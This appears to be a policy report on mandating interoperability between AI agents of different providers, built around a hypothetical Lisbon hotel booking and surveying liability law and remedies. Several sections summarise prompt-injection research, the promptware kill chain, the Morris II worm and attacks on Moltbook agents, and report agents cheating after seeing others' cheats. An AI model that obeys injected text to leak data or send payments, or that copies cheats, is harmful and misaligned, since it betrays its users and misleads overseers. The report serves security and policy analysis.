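| Filter on incoming and outgoing text | Successful requests for internal data | 100% | 23–48% |
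| The same filter | Documents with hidden code that got through | 100% | 91–94% |
| No checkout while messages are unread | Failed Claude Opus 5 orders and bookings that succeeded when rerun | 46% | 73% |
| Warning from an honest agent in the team chat | Agents that cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |

The filter was NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. It worked best against requests with an obvious warning sign, such as an internal address. It did little against unanswered tasks, where 85–91% of attacks still succeeded, perhaps because each message looks harmless on its own. Li and colleagues placed the filter between the user and the rest of the system, so messages from other agents reached the host agent unfiltered. A filter on the A2A connections might have caught more attacks.

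Filters also block some honest requests, which attack success rates don't measure. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter stops 60% of hostile requests and 1% of honest ones. For every 10,000 requests, it would stop 6 attacks and about 100 honest requests. If the filter made more mistakes with unfamiliar agents, small providers would lose the most customers, and B could defend the result as a security measure.

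The rule about unread messages is less burdensome, since it probably adds only a short delay. Ordinary code blocks the order until the agent has read the other agents' messages. With Claude Sonnet 5, the rule raised the success rate of reruns from 30% to 62%. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference. B could similarly refuse to confirm a room until the assistant had acknowledged the latest price and dates.

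In the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Averaged over the models, these teams caught 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, while a single agent caught 24 points more than ordinary teams. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. But Srinivasan and colleagues let the safety agent change any part of the software, a power no company would grant to a competitor's agent. Companies might accept a weaker version in which A checks the complete booking and C doesn't release the payment until A has confirmed it.

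Vaid's results show that catching a cheat may not prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning in the chat was much less effective if the automatic check had already accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated in that case. If companies share records of their agents' work, deleting rejected examples might be safer than labelling them. Vaid recommends testing this.

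### Whether a single supplier would be safer

If one company supplied everybody's agent, there would be fewer connections, which the exposure calculation seems to favour, but a flaw in that agent would affect all its users at once. The agents might also make the same choices at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents and people received the same traffic warning and chose a route. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had average travel times below 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. The paper attributes the agents' persistent avoidance of the emptier road to the combination of a common model and shared information.

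Zou's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a diversity of models limits an attack's reach. Suppose five suppliers with different models each serve a fifth of users, and an attacker finds an attack that works on one model. If the attack has a 15–50% chance of working on each of the others, it would threaten 32–60% of users on average, compared with 100% if there were one supplier. This assumes that attackers find the same total number of attacks in both cases, though they might find more with five products to search.

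However, the gain comes from having several suppliers, not from connecting them. Five suppliers whose agents never communicate would offer the same diversity and fewer routes for an attack to spread. The argument therefore supports a horizontal mandate only if small suppliers could not survive without one. It supports vertical access more strongly, since an assistant that can't work properly on a phone has little chance of becoming one of the five. Five brands would also provide little protection if they all licensed the same model, so a regulator concerned about single points of failure would need to count models as well as companies.

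## What incidents in deployed systems show

Most attacks in the laboratory experiments succeeded, but researchers had designed them for systems they could study closely. Studies of systems in everyday use have found many attempts to manipulate agents but few confirmed losses. Much of this evidence comes from ordinary web pages and from Moltbook, a social network where agents read one another's posts.

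### Hostile instructions on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to classify whether the text was out of place, and had people check the results. The last two steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

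Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One page sent AI systems to a second page that never finished loading. A few injections aimed to steal data, and some told the agent to delete every file on the user's computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw little sign of the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025.

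Google reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured the share of web pages that contain prompt injections. They searched 1.2 billion archived web pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases, then reviewed the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every three and a half years. But agents don't open pages at random, and someone who wants to mislead a booking agent will put the injection on a page about hotels.

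With two further sources, which scan internet servers directly, the total came to 15,387 injections. Some had more than one purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
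| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these injections come from website owners defending themselves against automated visitors. In the Common Crawl sample, the site's operator had placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had posted on the site, such as job advertisements. A malicious hotel description would reach B in the same way.

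Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injected instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when given plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The attacks on A2A's sample software succeeded far more often, probably because researchers had tailored them to that software.

Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would have missed a hotel description that politely asks for a passport number to confirm the price. The counts are therefore a minimum for crude attempts and give little indication of how common careful ones are.

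### A catalogue of multi-stage attacks

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has grown into a way of delivering malware. The security expert Bruce Schneier is one of the four authors. They use "promptware" for prompts that make an AI application carry out malicious activity, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

1. The attacker's text enters the model's input.
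2. The text overcomes the model's safety training.
3. The attack explores which data and tools the application can reach.
4. It stores instructions in the application's memory or data, so that they survive the session.
5. It opens a channel through which the attacker can send new commands.
6. It spreads to other applications, agents or users.
7. It achieves its aim, such as stealing data or money.

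An attack can skip stages. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, of which 22 involved at least four stages and none involved more than five. The share with at least four stages rose only from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the following period, though Brodt and colleagues see steady progress by attackers. They selected prominent cases, which may not be typical.

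The sixth stage matters most for connected agents, and 11 of the 36 cases reached it. One is Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in 2024. It arrived by email, and the recipient's AI assistant copied its malicious instructions into outgoing messages, which exposed other people's assistants. The worm didn't need an agent protocol because email already connects users of different providers. If B's agent reads email, it could receive such a message even if B refused every A2A connection.

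In 2025, hostile text on the software site GitHub caused Perplexity's Comet browser to leak data from a user's Gmail account. This resembles the Lisbon booking because text on one company's service misled a second company's agent into exposing data held by a third.

Most of the catalogue's 36 entries appear to be demonstrations by researchers. In the clearest financial loss, in November 2024, someone posed as an administrator and persuaded Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to release $47,000. But Freysa was a public game, and the money was the prize for doing this. The catalogue is therefore strong evidence of what attackers can do to real products, but much weaker evidence of how often criminals have done it.

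### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents. Many of them run on OpenClaw, software that can give an agent access to its owner's files and let it execute commands. By default, a connected agent reads and reacts to Moltbook posts every 30 minutes. The site is a useful test of what happens when agents with different owners exchange unvetted text. It only partly models a horizontal mandate, because the agents meet on one platform and do not provide services to each other's customers.

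The best-documented failure was in ordinary web security. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, Moltbook's founder said that AI had written all of the site's code. That code exposed a database key to every visitor, which would have been harmless if the database had limited what each visitor could see. It did not, so anyone could have taken 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords for OpenAI's services. Moltbook closed the last of the gaps about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

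The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and Moltbook had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined the timing of 226,938 posts. OpenClaw agents act on a regular timer, so irregular gaps between posts suggest that a person intervened. Li concluded that humans were responsible for most of the viral posts in which agents seemed to found religions or declare hostility to humanity.

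Hostile posts were common, though their number depends on the definition. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and labelled 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were manipulative rhetoric, the category in which human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. The 1.48% of posts that were explicitly malicious are more relevant to security. They included scams, attempts to steal passwords and commands to run on the owner's computer. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from Norway's Simula Research Laboratory, counted 506 prompt injections in 22,614 posts and comments, or about 2.2%.

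One malicious post in 68 is a far higher rate than one web page in 124,000. The two studies counted different things, since 10a Labs included ordinary scams, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Attackers seem to go where they expect to find agents, so an open network of agents could have a larger share of hostile participants than the web does. That would raise the risk per counterparty in the earlier exposure calculation.

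A few accounts produced much of the harmful material. The Simula report attributes 61% of one type of injection attempt to a single actor. 10a Labs reports that two accounts, probably run by the same operator, made 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them within one minute. Posting limits and a quick way to exclude the worst accounts would have prevented much of this.

### Whether Moltbook's agents obeyed hostile posts

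The best evidence from deployed systems is in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. The security company's researchers published posts linking to a harmless page they controlled. In less than a week, more than 1,000 agent endpoints (separate connections from which agents operate) opened the page from over 70 countries.

The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that in Zenity's laboratory tests, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly ignored crude injections. Posts that told a story worked much better, such as one that claimed to report an audit of the agents' network. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) classed 31.9% of the attacks they found on Moltbook as social engineering, meaning deception of the kind used on people, and only 3.7% as prompt injection. A filter for suspicious phrases would miss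 many of these deceptive posts.

Opening a link is harmless in itself, but it gives an attacker another page for instructions. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a more dangerous attempt, in which one account attracted readers with a post offering its owner's cryptocurrency key "in revenge" for abuse. Its other posts told agents to create a tool to transfer funds without asking for confirmation. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs did not establish whether anyone lost money, and 10a Labs did not measure whether hostile posts had compromised any agents.

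| Failure on Moltbook | Cause | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tokens, emails and messages | Badly configured database | Outsiders could read the data and take over accounts |
| Editable posts | Badly configured database | Researchers changed a live post |
| Visits to an outside page | Agents acted on other accounts' posts | Over 1,000 endpoints opened a harmless link |
| Attempted cryptocurrency theft | Posts designed to mislead agents | No confirmed loss |

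The two kinds of failure could have reinforced each other. While posts were editable, an attacker could have inserted instructions into a popular post and reached thousands of agents through an account they had no reason to suspect. If each post had been signed, agents could have detected the change by checking the signature.

### Why few cases between providers are public

None of these studies, whose data end by February 2026, documents a loss that one provider's agent caused to another provider's customer. Later disputes have mostly been about access. In September, for example, Amazon accused Meta's Muse of appearing to store customers' login details, but that is an alleged risk, not a known loss. An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, also treats the danger as a risk. It recommends human review of agents' actions, particularly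 when they deal with outside services or other users.

The simplest explanation for the lack of cases is that few agents from competing companies work together yet. The published figures on A2A are not enough to confirm this or rule it out. If it is true, the lack of cases would not be evidence of safety.

Attacks on AI assistants are also likely to be hard to detect, because a manipulated assistant acts with its user's real credentials and the resulting records can look normal. In Keysight's demonstration, the agent sent card details to the attacker and then carried on with the hotel booking. A customer who later finds a fraudulent charge would probably report it to her bank as ordinary card fraud, without knowing that an agent was involved.

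Companies may also know about incidents and not disclose them. EU data protection law requires them to report many leaks of personal data to a regulator, but those reports are not normally public. Companies appear to have no general duty to disclose that another company's agent misled theirs. They might not tell any authority about a loss that involves no personal data, such as twenty rooms held and never booked.

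Researchers could test some of these explanations. They could send harmless test attacks to consenting providers and measure how many the providers noticed. Banks could ask customers who report fraud whether an agent had handled the purchase. Low use would be the easiest explanation to check, because providers would only need to count requests from outside agents.

### What security agencies advise about outside agents

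On 1 May 2026, the American cyber security agency CISA announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

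The guidance warns that a company that fully trusts another agent can be harmed when an attacker takes over that agent. It also describes agent "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious agent under a name similar to a legitimate agent's. To reduce these risks, each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and agents should prove their identities to each other whenever they communicate. Organisations should keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse any agent not on it. They should also require fresh proof of identity before sensitive actions, human approval for high-impact ones, and a unified log of exchanges between agents.

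A horizontal mandate could follow most of this advice, but if B keeps its own registry of trusted agents, it can leave out A's assistant and cite official guidance as the reason. An independent registry, like the one that lets banks recognise licensed payment companies, would preserve the check without giving B a veto.

The limit on tasks is harder to reconcile with a mandate. Searching for rooms is probably low-risk, but sending a passport number or paying €420 is not. A duty that covered only searches would be consistent with the agencies' caution, but the user would have to complete the booking herself. A unified log is also easier to keep inside one organisation than across A, B and C, which may not want to share their records.

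*When AI agents interact*, from Australia's National AI Centre, advises organisations to assume that an agent they connect to anonymous people, services or agents may be attacked or manipulated. It also advises them to restrict what the agent can reach internally and to use agreed standards for the connection. This advice supports common protocols, but it also suggests that B should know who its counterparties are before letting them do much.

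### Why incidents don't give a rate

A single well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible. To estimate how often it happens, researchers also need to know how many interactions could have produced it. In the Zenity experiment, the estimated rate varies widely with the number used for comparison. A thousand endpoints would be 0.07% of Moltbook's registered agents, 2.5% of the roughly 39,500 accounts that posted during 10a Labs' study, or 5.9% of the owners. The rate should be based on the number of agents that read the posts, which the experiment did not establish.

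An absence of recorded incidents is also limited evidence of safety. Suppose companies recorded 10,000 bookings between their agents and found no harm. If the true incident rate were 0.03%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95% confidence level they could rule out only rates above 0.03%. If they noticed only one incident in ten, that limit would rise to 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents per million bookings.

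A duty to report refusals, like the one EU banks have, would therefore not be enough to estimate risk. Regulators would also need to know how many requests providers accepted and what share of incidents they were likely to detect.

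## Who answers when agents of several providers cause harm

A person who discovers she has lost money through her agent still has to find out which company should compensate her, and each company holds only part of the evidence. Suppose the Lisbon booking goes wrong as follows.

An attacker breaks into a hotel's account on B's site and adds to a room description that the hotel will hold the room only after it receives the guest's passport number and €420 in a certain bank account. B's agent passes the description to A's assistant, which the user has authorised to spend up to €450 on a hotel. The assistant treats the added text as an instruction, approves the payment and sends the passport number. C executes the payment. The user has lost €420 and has no room, and the attacker has her passport number.

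### What each company's records contain

| Company | What its records probably contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user's request and limit, the description as it arrived, the approval of the payment | Who wrote the sentence and who owns the bank account |
| B | The assistant's request, the three offers, the login that changed the description | Any trace of the payment or the passport number |
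| C | The amount, the receiving account, the time and a valid signature | The description, and whether a booking exists |

A knows the most about what happened, but it can't tell whether the hotel, an attacker or B wrote the sentence. B could find the login that made the change, but it has no reason to look because it saw only an assistant that asked for offers and never booked. The transfer looks like any other to C. Only a fourth company, the attacker's bank, knows who opened the receiving account.

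The records are also hard to join. A and B share a task number, and A and C share a payment reference, but B and C may have no identifier in common. If A deletes its log, nobody can connect the hotel description to the payment. A also has a reason to withhold the log, since it shows A's assistant following a stranger's instructions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems whose members accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The Lisbon booking takes place in an open environment if the three companies have no contract with each other, and A then can't make B search its records without going to court. A mandate could supply the common rules, but only if it covered records as well as access.

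### Contract and agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. Software is neither, so A's assistant cannot be the user's legal agent, however independently it works. The American appeals court in the Perplexity case treated the shopping assistant as its user's tool. If courts take the same view of contracts, the assistant's booking counts as the user's own.

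The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's 2024 model law on automated contracting follows this approach. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other side cannot rely on the action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. If the assistant books 19 May instead of 12 May, B has no way to know of the mistake, so the booking probably binds the user. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

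In the fraud, she has no contract with B to cancel, and she is unlikely to be able to recover her money from the attacker. Her remaining claims are against A, for performing its service badly, and against B, for passing on false information. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer its website chatbot had given about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. B's agent similarly presented the description as part of B's offer. But the Canadian passenger had read the chatbot's answer himself, whereas here only A's assistant read the description. A's terms of service may also limit what it owes her. Under EU law, unfair terms do not bind consumers, but whether these terms are unfair would depend on their wording and on the national court.

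### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product and treats anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name as its manufacturer. A and B would therefore both count as manufacturers, even if they license their models from someone else.

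The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The older rules still apply to an assistant launched before then, though lawyers may argue about when a service that changes every week becomes a new product. Member states must also write the directive into national law, and not all are ready. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

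The directive would not help the user with either of her losses. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. A payment to the wrong account is not on this list, and her passport number has not been destroyed or corrupted. Banks may not want to cover such losses either. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

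The directive would be much more useful to her if the hostile sentence had made the assistant delete her family photos. She would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss. A court would consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the assistant, so A could hardly argue that hostile text from outside was unforeseeable. The attacker's role would not reduce what A owed her. If A and B were both liable, she could claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it.

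She could also obtain some of the missing records. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order a company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. But the order covers only evidence the company has, and the directive doesn't require anyone to keep logs.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back.

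### The AI Act, data protection and payments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties along the supply chain but gives the user no right to compensation. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with its provider on what information and technical help they will give. High-risk systems must also produce logs automatically. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring but not hotel bookings, so the Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the duties does not affect bookings.

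Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to give documentation to businesses that build on those models. This would help A understand the model inside its assistant, but not B's agent.

Data protection law offers the user more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, A must report the leak of her passport number to a regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak is unlikely to put her at risk. She can claim compensation from A if A broke the rules and this harmed her. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's highest court held that the organisation must prove its security was adequate, and that a person's fear of misuse can count as harm. A would therefore have to prove that its protection against prompt injection was adequate, even though nobody has solved that problem.

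Her claim against B is weaker. Companies involved in the same processing of personal data can each owe the full compensation, but B never received the passport number, and a court might decide that A's transfer to the attacker was a separate act.

Whether she gets the €420 back depends largely on the wording of her authorisation, because her bank has to refund only payments she did not authorise. If she allowed the assistant to pay only B, the transfer to the attacker was probably unauthorised. If she allowed it to pay "any hotel in Lisbon up to €450", C can argue that it followed valid instructions. A broad authorisation is more convenient because the assistant asks fewer questions, but it can shift the loss from the bank to the user.

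### Whether a provider should answer for an agent it had to admit

Now suppose the harm runs in the other direction. A mandate obliges B to accept requests from A, a provider it would otherwise have turned away. A's assistant picks up hostile text on a web page and passes it to B's agent, which then cancels the reservation of another guest, who has never heard of A.

There is a good case for not holding B liable. Companies usually answer for partners they chose, but B would be paying for risks it could neither vet nor refuse, which a small company may not be able to afford. A might also take less care if B paid for A's mistakes. EU law already protects internet access providers, which carry other people's traffic without selecting or changing it, from liability for its contents.

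But B's agent reads the message and acts on it rather than just carrying traffic, and B alone decides whether a message from one customer's assistant can cancel another customer's room. If B were exempt, it would have less reason to build a safeguard against this. The guest also has a contract with B, and it seems unreasonable to make her pursue a company she may not be able to identify.

Two provisions of the Product Liability Directive bear on this question, though lawmakers did not write them for interoperability mandates. One also makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component that someone connects to its product within the manufacturer's control, which includes connections it authorises or consents to. If a company connects to an outside agent only because the law requires it, the company could argue that it never consented. The other provision counts a digital service as a component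 only if the product would lose one of its functions without it, so the outside agent might not qualify.

Second, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. B could cite the mandate, but this defence should usually fail because the mandate would require B to receive the message, not to let its agent obey it. The defence would be stronger if lawmakers prescribed an interface so rigid that B couldn't add its own checks, which is a good reason not to prescribe one.

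A reasonable compromise is for B to compensate its own customer and then recover the money from A if A was at fault. Banks and outside payment companies already divide losses in roughly this way. This works only if B can identify A and A can pay, so a mandate that admits anonymous or uninsured providers would leave B to cover the loss.

### How often people and models find the cause

The compromise also requires someone to establish that A was at fault. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this task, in which an investigator receives the log of a failed job and must name the agent responsible and the step where that agent went wrong.

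Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling which agent was responsible and at which step. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. Language models given the same task identified the agent correctly at best 53.5% of the time, and the step 14.2% of the time.

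The study calls an agent's error at a given step decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had someone corrected that step and the later steps adjusted to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

In the Lisbon example, any one of three corrections would have saved the €420: B's agent could have removed the sentence, A's assistant could have ignored it, or C could have refused the payment. Under the definition, B's agent is responsible because it acted first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns responsibility to a later component if that component had the job of catching the mistake and could still have done so. Under that rule, A would be responsible if its job was to screen incoming text, or C if its job was to check the payee. Even with a perfect log, a court would still have to decide whose job it was to catch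 the mistake, which is what the companies would dispute.

The results have improved considerably since 2025:

| Experiment | Failures | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results (2025) | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, same failures | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, deliberately inserted errors | 300 (89 for the agent) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
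| Guo and colleagues, average of five sets | 1,228 | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 220 | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps drew on information from earlier ones, and then to trace how a mistake spread. Accuracy depends heavily on the method. When the same models read the whole log at once, they found the right step in only 15–18% of the original failures.

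*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received, which helps to separate the agent that made a mistake from those that repeated it. Its accuracy varies widely. On the one hand-built system in the original test, whose failures arose naturally, it found the faulty step only 31% of the time.

The scores on inserted errors probably overstate what these tools can do. Researchers add these errors to successful runs, and the insertion can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that read each step in isolation. It found 95–100% of the faulty steps in two of the systems with inserted errors. In a separate test, a similar classifier was right on 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones.

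In all these experiments, the investigator has one log that covers every agent. The last row of the table comes closest to a dispute between companies because it leaves out the agents' inputs and the system description, but it still includes every agent's outputs. In the Lisbon case, A would have its own log and B's messages, but no information about how B's agent worked. Researchers could test this situation with existing data by deleting everything one agent produced except its messages to the others. They could also add an attacker who tries to shift the blame.

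A tool that identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of failures could still help an investigator choose where to look first. Its output should not determine who pays, particularly if one of the companies in the dispute supplied the model the tool uses.

### What the proposed remedies would settle

Each of the main proposals would settle a different part of the Lisbon case.

| Remedy | What it would settle | What it would leave open | Cost in privacy |
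|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Which agent sent the description and which approved the payment | Who wrote the sentence | Companies can link an agent's actions over time |
| Authenticated delegation | Whether the user allowed this payment | Why the assistant made it | Companies may learn who the user is |
| Shared incident records | How the sentence led to the payment | Who should pay | More copies of her personal data |
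| Insurance | Where her €420 comes from | Who was at fault | Insurers see the records behind each claim |
| Market rules | Which agents may trade, and on what terms | Who compensates her for this loss | Each agent needs a lasting track record |

**Agent identifiers.** In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and considers them most justified for actions such as financial transactions. A may run millions of copies of its assistant, so an identifier for the product would not show which copy read the description. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers could also link an action to the user, the developer and the company that runs the agent.

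In the Lisbon case, the identifiers would point to two agents whose owners are honest, not to the attacker, who used a hotel's stolen login and needed no agent. Criminals could also steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns.

China has built a national system meant to protect users' identities. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is, while the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Companies see neither, and to connect an agent to a person, an investigator has to compel both agencies. The builders admit that the safeguard is organisational and that a state able to compel both agencies can defeat it. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026 and published no measurements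 beforehand. For a €420 dispute, going through two government agencies could also cost more than the loss.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining three digital credentials. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third is a signed statement of what the agent may do for the user. Like AP2's signed authorisations, this statement lets another company check the user's permission, but it applies to any task, not only purchases.

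In South and colleagues' example of a holiday booking, the user authorises purchases from specific booking services, up to a spending limit that ordinary software enforces, instead of giving the model a card number and telling it to stay within budget. If she had authorised payments only to B, C would have had to reject the attacker's account. This could have prevented the loss of the money, but not the leak of the passport number.

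This approach is harder to apply when agents delegate to other agents. If A's assistant asks B's agent to make a booking, and B's agent asks a third agent, each company needs to verify that the permission came from the user. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard allows this. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that companies check the whole chain and that no agent receive broader permissions than the one before it. The rule is sensible, but a longer chain reveals the user's identity to more companies. B can quote a price without knowing who the user is, so a law could require full delegation credentials for bookings and payments and leave searches anonymous.

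**Shared incident records.** A, B and C could attach the same reference number to everything they record about a booking and agree to release those records if a customer complains. This would fill the gap between B and C. If B also signed each message it sends, A could prove, without seeing anything else in B's system, that the hostile sentence came through B.

Companies have legitimate reasons to resist going further, because full logs contain trade secrets, other customers' data and the leaked passport number. Each company could keep its own part of the logs and disclose it only to an independent investigator, which would limit the number of copies.

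Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers of digital products to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a security flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This duty could reveal an attack on A's assistant, but it does not require A, B and C to combine their records, and the user doesn't automatically receive the report.

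**Insurance.** An insurer could repay the €420 quickly and argue with the companies afterwards. Compulsory cover would also protect B against an outside provider that can't pay. But the cover is hard to price. Even after 10,000 bookings without a recorded incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 0.3% if companies miss most incidents. At €420 per incident, the expected loss per booking could be up to 12.6 cents in the first case and €1.26 in the second. An insurer that charged for the worse case might price small providers out of the market.

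A flaw in a popular assistant could also affect thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers can absorb many small, unrelated losses more easily than a large number of claims at once, so they would probably cap their cover.

**Market rules.** *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents trade in controlled markets with audits, reputations and economic incentives for safe behaviour. Market design is the first of its four layers of defence; the others are the safety of individual agents, monitoring and regulation. The paper is mainly about a future in which many specialised agents together match general human intelligence, but it also describes how hard it already is to trace responsibility among many participants.

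Their market would be separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and a person would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. That check might have stopped the transfer to the attacker. It would also apply to every ordinary hotel payment, though a less restrictive version could cover only payments to new payees.

Reputations would help A avoid agents that often pass on hostile text. But a system that gives established agents priority would make it harder for newcomers to win business. A provider that can easily register a new agent can also escape a bad reputation. Preventing this requires a lasting link between each agent and the company or person behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to judge whether identity systems for agents would be practical at scale.

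## Proposed forms of a mandate compared

Which agents a law makes providers admit will partly determine how often losses like the one in Lisbon occur and who can be made to pay for them. A government has at least five options. It could (1) rely on competition law, (2) oblige large platforms to admit any agent a user has authorised, (3) open sensitive functions only to certified agents, (4) require support for a common protocol, or (5) extend the EU's messaging rule to agents. A detailed American bill sets out the second option, and a think tank has proposed the third for Android. The last two have to be pieced together from proposals and rules for other purposes.

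### Competition law, case by case

In comments to France's competition authority, ICLE argues that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI companies that exclude rivals. Its main example is an Italian investigation, opened in July 2025, into whether Meta illegally tied its assistant to WhatsApp. To prove tying, the Italian authority must show that messaging and the assistant are separate products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users cannot get WhatsApp without the assistant, and that the arrangement could exclude rivals. The European Commission used similar reasoning against Google over Android and against Facebook over Marketplace.

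This approach binds nobody until an authority has evidence of harm, and it can account for differences between rivals. ICLE points out that some assistants affected by Meta's later ban, such as ChatGPT, had other ways to reach users, while smaller ones such as Luzia and Zapia did not.

Scott Morton replies that case-by-case enforcement can take a decade to produce a remedy. Tying law is also a poor fit for B, which refuses to deal with A's assistant but bundles nothing. ICLE's white paper also calls for rethinking the overall architecture of the EU's DMA for AI.

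### A right to send an authorised agent

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would give users of large online platforms a right to act through an agent of their choice. Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. According to the U.S. Senate's record, he is the only sponsor and the bill went to the commerce committee. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The details below come from the June draft.

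The duty would apply to services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, including shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services. Each would have to maintain an interface that lets an authorised agent do what the user can do. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), an explanation from Warner's office, mentions travel booking as one use.

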